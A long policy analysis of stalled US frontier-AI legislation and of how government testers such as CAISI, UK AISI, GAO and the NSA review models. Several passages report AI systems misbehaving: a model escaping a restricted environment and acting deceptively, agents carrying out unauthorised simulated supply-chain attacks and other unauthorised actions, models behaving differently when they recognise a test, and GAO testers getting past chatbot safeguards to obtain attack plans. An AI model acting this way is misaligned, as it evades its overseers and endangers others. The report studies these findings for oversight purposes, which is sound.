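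California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

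Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computation. His objection to size thresholds therefore can't have been decisive by itself. The duties had changed much more than the threshold, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. After the veto, Newsom also asked Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and others to study the subject, so he may have learned enough in a year to accept a lighter law. The record doesn't show how much weight he gave to the evidence and how much to the companies' views.

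Congress has acted on AI when it agreed about the harm. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. But in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who had both campaigned for AI legislation, list earlier bills that failed despite support from both parties. Those bills dealt with deceptive AI in elections and with personal data.

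Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the way the Senate gathered information. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine private forums on AI where technology executives could talk to senators and no reporters could check what they said. The forums led to a 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press story. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

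Developers know far more about their models than any senator does, which makes it hard to write a rule about which abilities are too dangerous. This knowledge gap is a much weaker reason to delay a rule requiring developers to disclose what they know. California and New York started with disclosure, but Congress has not passed even a disclosure law.

### Fear of losing to China

Trump has given competition with China as a reason to hold back on regulation. He was due to sign an early version of Executive Order 14409 on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the event. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (PBS). He signed a weaker version in June.

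This motive is hard to separate from lobbying. Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Sacks also argues that regulation would help China win, so Trump may have been repeating an argument he had just heard or one he already believed.

The administration has not always put the race with China first. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026, ten days before Trump cancelled the signing, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Advanced chips would probably help Chinese developers more than a 30-day review would slow American ones.

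Fear of losing the American lead in AI to China also doesn't explain why the states moved faster than Congress. California's law covers most of the leading American developers, so if regulation threatened that lead, the state law would do much of the same damage as a federal one. China has required its own companies to register public AI services since 2023. The fear matters mainly because the president, who can veto a bill, seems to share it.

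### Lobbying and campaign money

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and both got much of their money from the AI industry. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

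The best-known contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports slightly more, with $15 million from Public First for Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores lost although his side spent almost twice as much, so the result is poor evidence that money decides these races. It may still have worried other legislators who were thinking of writing an AI law.

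The overall results are also hard to interpret. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future spent much of its money on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. It also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, and over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won Florida's election for governor and then endorsed state AI rules.

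Lobbying is more effective at stopping a bill than at passing one, because opponents need to block it at only one stage. A bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

The companies also faced this problem in 2025, when they wanted Congress to act. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House advisers, including Sacks, supported the moratorium, but the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it from the bill.

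European companies had more success with a smaller request. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions. It said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the change had taken effect, moving the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

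The EU had a practical reason for the delay as well as a political one, because the standards were late. It kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which already had a Code of Practice. If lobbying had been the only cause of the delay, the largest AI developers would probably have got a postponement too, since many of them had wanted one.

### The fight over state laws

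The moratorium was part of Trump's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. It would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving federal money for broadband. Senator Maria Cantwell co-sponsored the amendment that removed it from the bill. Her statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents.

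Opposition to the moratorium was less complete than the vote suggests, and a narrower ban might have passed. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort for a moratorium, had agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the all-night session, the legal blog Inside Privacy reports, and Cruz then voted with nearly everyone else to remove the provision.

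Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), as the order is titled, argues that 50 sets of rules would burden start-ups and that the country is in a race with its adversaries. Trump used the order to create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and to tell the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also asked his advisers to draft a pre-emption law, because an executive order cannot cancel a state statute.

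The pressure had mixed results. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill much like SB 53. A committee passed it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary that June with 69.5 percent of the vote.

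Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original when he signed it, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change. The governors of New York, Illinois and Connecticut signed AI laws after Trump's order. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to an industry count cited by Broadband Breakfast.

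In Congress, pre-emption of state laws has become a condition for passing other AI legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would have paired federal duties with a three-year freeze on state AI laws. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had written to oppose the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said later (Keith). At METR's average rate, there would be about five and a half doublings in three years.

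The dispute is now about whether federal law should be a ceiling, which stops states from doing more, or a floor, which lets them add stronger rules. Trahan has moved to supporting a floor. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast. The industry would accept a federal law mainly to have one set of rules, so it would gain much less from a floor. The trade association CCIA estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster.

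The best evidence that politics has delayed the law is the disagreement between Obernolte and Trahan. They had already settled on the main federal duties, but Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes, which include stronger protection for state laws.

### Committees and technical staff

Congress divides its work among committees whose leaders guard their jurisdiction, and AI falls under many of these committees. The Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in the House Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025 without a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

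In November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee on AI. He sent the idea to both candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen wanted a joint committee with the House (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, said he wanted to see the details. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own authority. Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December, and he has not said what he will do.

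A new committee might help senators learn about AI, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a law. In 2007 the House created a select committee on climate change that could hold hearings but not write legislation. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 still came from the regular Energy and Commerce Committee. Committee rivalry can delay a bill by months, but this one failed because it lacked 60 votes in the Senate.

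Congress also has few technical experts of its own. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions since the 1970s. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to respond to incidents partly through its members' industry contacts, so it may have to ask developers what went wrong with their own models. But state legislatures generally have fewer experts than Congress and have still passed AI laws, so the shortage is more likely to affect the quality of a law than whether it passes.

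### What the next Congress could settle

The elections of November 2026 removed some of the usual obstacles. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure doesn't show how many were thinking about frontier models, because many voters were angry about data centres' use of water and electricity.

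Democrats will still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto they would need two thirds of each chamber, which means the support of 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if everyone votes. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted by the Associated Press, thinks Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework the White House sent to Congress in March. Doing so would make a veto less likely, but the framework would displace state AI laws.

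The pacing problem best explains why the EU's first draft missed general-purpose models and why computation thresholds go out of date. Uncertainty about the harms and opposition from large developers seem to explain the veto of SB 1047. Pre-emption failed in the 2025 Senate vote because the states fought for their own powers. Congress failed to pass a frontier law in 2026 mostly for political reasons, since a bipartisan bill existed by July and the president was hostile to regulation. However, the bill had been before Congress for only a little over three months by the elections, and many ordinary bills take longer.

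The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 and lasts two years, long enough for another 3.7 doublings at METR's average rate. If both chambers pass a frontier bill in 2027 and Trump vetoes it, it would be hard to argue that legislatures are too slow. If a bill gets through committee and then fails in the Senate over state laws, pre-emption would be the main obstacle. If committees spend 2027 holding hearings and never send a bill to the floor, the cause would be harder to identify, because rivalry, lack of expertise and quiet lobbying could each lead to that outcome.

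Even a law that passes could also support the argument that lawmaking is too slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect only 18 months after it passed. By then the models might have changed so much that the regulator would have to start by rewriting its tests.

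## Whether government reviewers can find the dangers, and who checks them

Government testers already examine frontier models and don't need a new law to do so. People who want a larger government role assume that these testers can recognise a dangerous model. Critics of secret review worry that outsiders couldn't tell if the testers were wrong or officials ignored them. Most of the public evidence on the testers' skill comes from Britain and from Congress's auditors, because American reviewers have published little since June 2026.

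### CAISSI and UK AISI

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The estimate that UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget leaves out the loan and so puts that budget at $10 million.

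CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was CAISSI's acting director, and other staff had left, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

The centre still has some very good staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, or making models do what people intend. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one of the centre's best public results. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after more work they found a way to exploit them that succeeded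 about half the time.

UK AISI seems to find more vulnerabilities than CAISSI. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several that UK AISI found and none that CAISSI found. This is fair evidence that UK AISI, the larger institute, gets more done, but developers decide what goes into those documents and may have left out some of CAISSI's findings because they were classified.

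More money would help only if the centre could hire with it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISSI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. The June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million. But *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies.

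The NSA is much larger than either centre. It is also harder to assess, because it has not published results from its model reviews.

### What UK AISI's cyber tests found

UK AISI tests hacking ability in two main ways. One is a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each task tests a skill such as finding a flaw in a program. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

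The other test uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step break-in at a company. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in six of ten, and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

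Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do a task, but are too few to show how often it will succeed. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 3 and 56 percent. Ten failures are even less informative. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35 percent of the time, so testers could easily conclude that it couldn't do the task. An attacker who tried 30 times with the same model would have a 96 percent chance of at least one success, unless someone noticed the failures and shut the attack down.

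The tests have been good at tracking how quickly models' hacking ability is growing. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, though the institute did not know whether this was the start of a new, faster trend.

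It is much less clear how much harm a high score predicts. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* points out that UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A real company may have staff who notice a break-in at the tenth step and stop it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a related argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards at its public launch, so the launch does not show what would have happened without them.

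Reviewers can therefore pass a model that is more dangerous than its score suggests, or hold back one that would have done little harm. The second mistake is harder to discover, because nobody sees what a delayed model would have done.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, used Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as ordinary customers, without telling the developers. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked for the work. GAO published the results on 18 November.

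GAO investigators chose four widely used American AI platforms and randomly assigned two to a scenario about causing mass casualties and two to one about economic damage. All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). After consulting experts, GAO concluded that the resulting plans were "largely viable".

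The plans contained errors, and GAO did not test every instruction or claim that an attack would have worked. Its investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, so a beginner might have done worse. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added.

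Anthropic raised the more serious problem that GAO had no comparison group attempting the same tasks with only a search engine and a library. Without one, the tests cannot show uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026)). GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. It also accepted that four trials were too few for statistical conclusions and that nobody should use them to rank the platforms.

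The tests are better evidence about safeguards. They show that a skilled and persistent person could get past the protections on all four products in a day's work. The developers say they have strengthened their products since then. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 earlier responses and found that it generally refused more often or gave safer answers, but nobody outside the company has checked this.

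GAO could do all this without an agreement, a security clearance or a new law. An undercover customer also finds out what the public can get from a model. A review that tested only versions with reduced safeguards would miss badly protected products, which GAO's results suggest are common.

### What a hacking benchmark leaves out

Neither of GAO's scenarios depended on the model being good at hacking. The cyber-only benchmark in Trump's order could therefore miss a model that helps someone plan a physical attack.

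The order's most important omission is that a poor result on a test for chemical or biological danger is not a reason for review. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had shut down several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Government testers do work on this danger. OpenAI has had CAISSI test its models' chemical and biological abilities, and has worked with government testers on its safeguards against biological misuse.

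Starting with a cyber benchmark is practical because a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network worked, often within minutes. Finding out whether a model helps someone make a pathogen may take months of laboratory work with volunteers, who can practise only on harmless substitutes. Mythos had also made hacking the urgent problem by the time officials wrote the order. But these reasons don't justify having only a cyber benchmark. The unpublished framework may already cover more than the order does.

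Loss of control is harder to test for, because the danger is in what a model does without being asked. Early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless and deceptive actions to complete ordinary assignments, and in one case escaped a restricted environment (Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). A benchmark that tells a model to hack something and scores the result would not detect this tendency.

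In September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The institute published its findings 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

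Such tests require someone to check everything a model did, not only whether it finished the job. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods would check whether an AI agent had booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

### What reviewers can miss in 30 days

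A model may look less capable than it is if testers spend too little on computing. Mythos Preview's results in UK AISI's tests kept improving as the testers let it work for longer. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports Drew Breunig's conclusion that attackers and defenders will compete partly on how much computing they can pay for. A centre with a budget of $15 million a year cannot match what a hostile government could spend on one important target.

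A review also covers only one version of a model. The version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower came about a month after the original April version. A 30-day government review of only the April version would have been out of date almost as soon as it was finished.

Some weaknesses appear only when many people use a model. The Fable 5 jailbreak, for instance, surfaced after launch despite long official testing. Developers have also reported that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. A longer review would reduce the problem of computing time but would do much less about the other problems. Continuing to test models after release would help more, and no law prevents the government from doing so.

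UK AISI's own accident, which its larger budget did not prevent, shows that skilled testers can also create danger. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during the institute's July tests, and that the institute knew of no real-world harm from them. According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute has since been redesigning its tests so that containment does not depend on a model staying within its limits.

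On the public record, government reviewers can detect large increases in hacking ability and find flaws that developers missed. They have a much weaker record of predicting whether safeguards will hold and what a model will do over months of use. There is no public record by which to judge the NSA.

### Who checks the threshold

The Federation of American Scientists objects that when the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and applies it, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. For example, the test might overrate models that are good at puzzles and underrate those that can plan a long attack, and the people who chose the test would also judge the results.

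Many regulators, including the Federal Aviation Administration, also apply standards they wrote themselves, but those standards are public and companies can appeal. The officials the NSA's director must consult are a weaker check because they all work for the same president. Outside assessors like those the federation proposes would help most if they could disagree with the NSA in writing.

### The case for a secret benchmark

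Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the review system but concedes that publishing the benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect, which is the main reason for classifying the test. A developer could also train its model to do badly on a published test.

These reasons justify hiding the test questions, but not necessarily the threshold or the procedure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release. She points out that export-control rules have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A company could therefore work out its own obligations.

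The comparison is imperfect because hacking ability can't be measured as simply as key length. The government could still publish a rough screen, such as an amount of training computation or a score on a public cyber test, and keep the final test secret. GAO's report is a useful example of partial disclosure. It withheld the prompts, the methods and the names attached to each result, but included the companies' replies and enough information for the public to debate what the results meant.

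Keeping the framework itself secret is harder to defend. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish it. The large developers have read the framework, but most open-source developers have not, and they know only from press reports that it excludes open models. A small company deciding whether to publish its weights would want to read that exclusion for itself, even if the White House might argue that the exclusion means such developers don't need the framework.

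Neither the government nor a developer has to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place. In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. The public cannot tell whether reviewers found anything or OpenAI changed the model as a result.

### Unpublished criteria for trusted partners

Early access to a covered model can give a company an advantage over its competitors. If two banks run similar software and only one has the model, that bank can find and repair flaws in its software weeks before the other. A security company with early access could sell a better service than its competitors. The government helps developers choose the trusted partners that get early access, but it has published no criteria for choosing them.

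Officials have a reason not to publish the partners' names, since spies could use a list to work out where to look for a copy of the model. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would reveal much less. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. A water company could then show that it met the standard, and a rejected applicant would at least know what to ask about.

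### An agency that uses software flaws

The NSA defends American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones, often through flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. It now reviews models that can find many such flaws. If a model finds an important flaw during a review, the agency may be tempted to keep it for spying instead of telling the maker.

Several American agencies decide together whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret, through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the government published in 2017. The NSA has disclosed serious flaws, including one in Windows that Microsoft repaired in January 2020 after the agency reported it. It also kept the flaw later used in the WannaCry attack secret for years. It is not publicly known whether flaws found during a model review go through this process, or how many are reported to the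 companies that could fix them.

The NSA's history also gives reason to doubt its advice. In 2006 NIST approved an NSA-designed method of generating random numbers. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a key to predict its output. In 2013, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, NIST told people to stop using the method. This history helps explain why, as Hickok argues, very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

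The NSA's defenders can reply that its experience of breaking into networks makes it a good judge of these models. Britain accepts a milder version of this argument, since UK AISI draws on experts from part of GCHQ. But GCHQ does not decide which models the institute tests or what it publishes.

### The Pentagon as customer and overseer

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which buys AI models and wants the best ones. The chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, told Sabin in *Future of Cybersecurity* that the command intends to test and deploy the strongest models available, regardless of politics or country of origin. Cyber Command's commander has traditionally also directed the NSA, so the same officer could be deciding whether a model is dangerous while preparing to use it.

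It is hard to predict how being a customer would bias a reviewer. An eager customer might pass a model quickly, or it might label more models as covered to see them early. It also has good reasons to look for defects. Cyber Command's plans show that some military staff were interested in Anthropic's models while the Pentagon was trying to remove them. This suggests that those staff judge models on their merits, but it could also mean that they wanted the product more than they wanted to enforce the ban.

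### Favouritism

Officials who use secret criteria and don't have to explain themselves could help companies they like. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that Trump's AI executive order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

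The government's treatment of Anthropic is the main evidence for this. A court found that the February measures against the company were retaliation, although an appeals court later upheld one of the Pentagon's designations. Some officials also thought the White House had removed Burns from CAISI because it was quarrelling with Anthropic, his former employer.

Transformer's account of the June export order describes a contest for influence among people with access to Trump, including David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but the test had little effect on the decision. If this account is right, better testing alone would not have produced a better decision.

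There is also substantial evidence against simple favouritism. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 although it had no comparable quarrel with the administration. The record fits a system whose decisions depend on which officials are involved at least as well as it fits one designed to punish Anthropic, and companies would find either hard to plan for.

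### Why CAISSI stopped publishing

In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the new executive order into effect. The centre continued to test models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. In May the White House had also told the centre to take down an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

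The agencies finished the framework by August, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing results. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. A two-month pause while officials decided which results were safe to publish would have been easy to justify.

The government had withheld test results before. In October 2024 about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems in a two-day NIST exercise and found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report on the exercise, and people familiar with it said NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult even under Biden.

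Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

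Both effects are possible, and the centre did lack influence in June. But an informal arrangement leaves few records, so it would be hard to find out later who had changed a report. Publishing would be the simplest safeguard, because scientists could then check whether the conclusions matched the data. UK AISI has continued to publish, including a report on its own accident.

Moving the centre might not make it more independent. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed putting it in the Energy, State or War departments, but all three answer to the president. A law that fixed the centre's duties and required it to publish would protect it better than moving it would.

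### Congress, inspectors general and the courts

Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives GAO no role and leaves no way to get information through freedom-of-information requests. She overstates the last point, because an executive order cannot override the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy has already sued under the act for the framework, but the government withheld every record it found. Other checks also exist, at least formally.

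| Check | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Committees of Congress | Demand classified briefings, issue subpoenas, attach conditions to money | Members generally cannot publish classified findings |
| Government Accountability Office | Audit agencies at Congress's request; test public models | Limited access to intelligence agencies' core activities |
| Inspectors general | Read classified files and take complaints from staff | The president can remove them |
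| Courts | Overturn unlawful orders; examine records the government withholds | Somebody has to sue and show harm |

Congress probably has the most power of these. Federal law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but the White House could argue that testing a company's product isn't an intelligence activity. From January 2027, Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI. A committee could ask how many models the NSA has reviewed without asking how the test worked.

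The NSA, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department each have an inspector general, whose staff could follow a single model through the process. They might be the best people to check for favouritism, because they can compare secret files on different companies. No inspector general is publicly known to have done this. Their independence also suffered in January 2025, when Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not give them their jobs back. The defence secretary can also stop some of the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries on security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress.

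Courts can check the government most effectively when it has imposed a formal penalty. Anthropic could challenge its designation because it could point to a signed document and lost business. A developer that delayed a release for two weeks after a telephone call from an official would have much less evidence. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for judicial review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. A company may also be reluctant to sue a government that will soon review its next model.

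### Evidence that would settle these disputes

The government could test its reviewers by having an outside team train several models, hide a dangerous ability or habit in some of them, and see what the reviewers find in 30 days. In a smaller exercise in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could question the model but could not examine its inner workings or training data. This suggests that reviewers' access may matter as much as their skill.

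The NSA or CAISSI could also check its reviews against real releases, by recording its predictions for each model before release and comparing them with the jailbreaks, attacks and accidents of the following six months. If reviewers kept missing serious problems, the review would be doing little good, but if they predicted most of them, developers would find it hard to argue against review. To settle Anthropic's objection to the GAO tests, researchers would need to give similar people the same harmless practice task and let only half of them use a model.

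The most useful evidence about favouritism would be a list of the dates when each developer submitted a model, when the NSA decided and when officials raised no further objection. Averages would mean little with only about half a dozen frontier developers, so investigators would have to look for pairs of models with similar test results but very different waits. An inspector general could do this without revealing the threshold. The same inquiry could count the software flaws reviewers found using each model and how many they reported to the software's makers.
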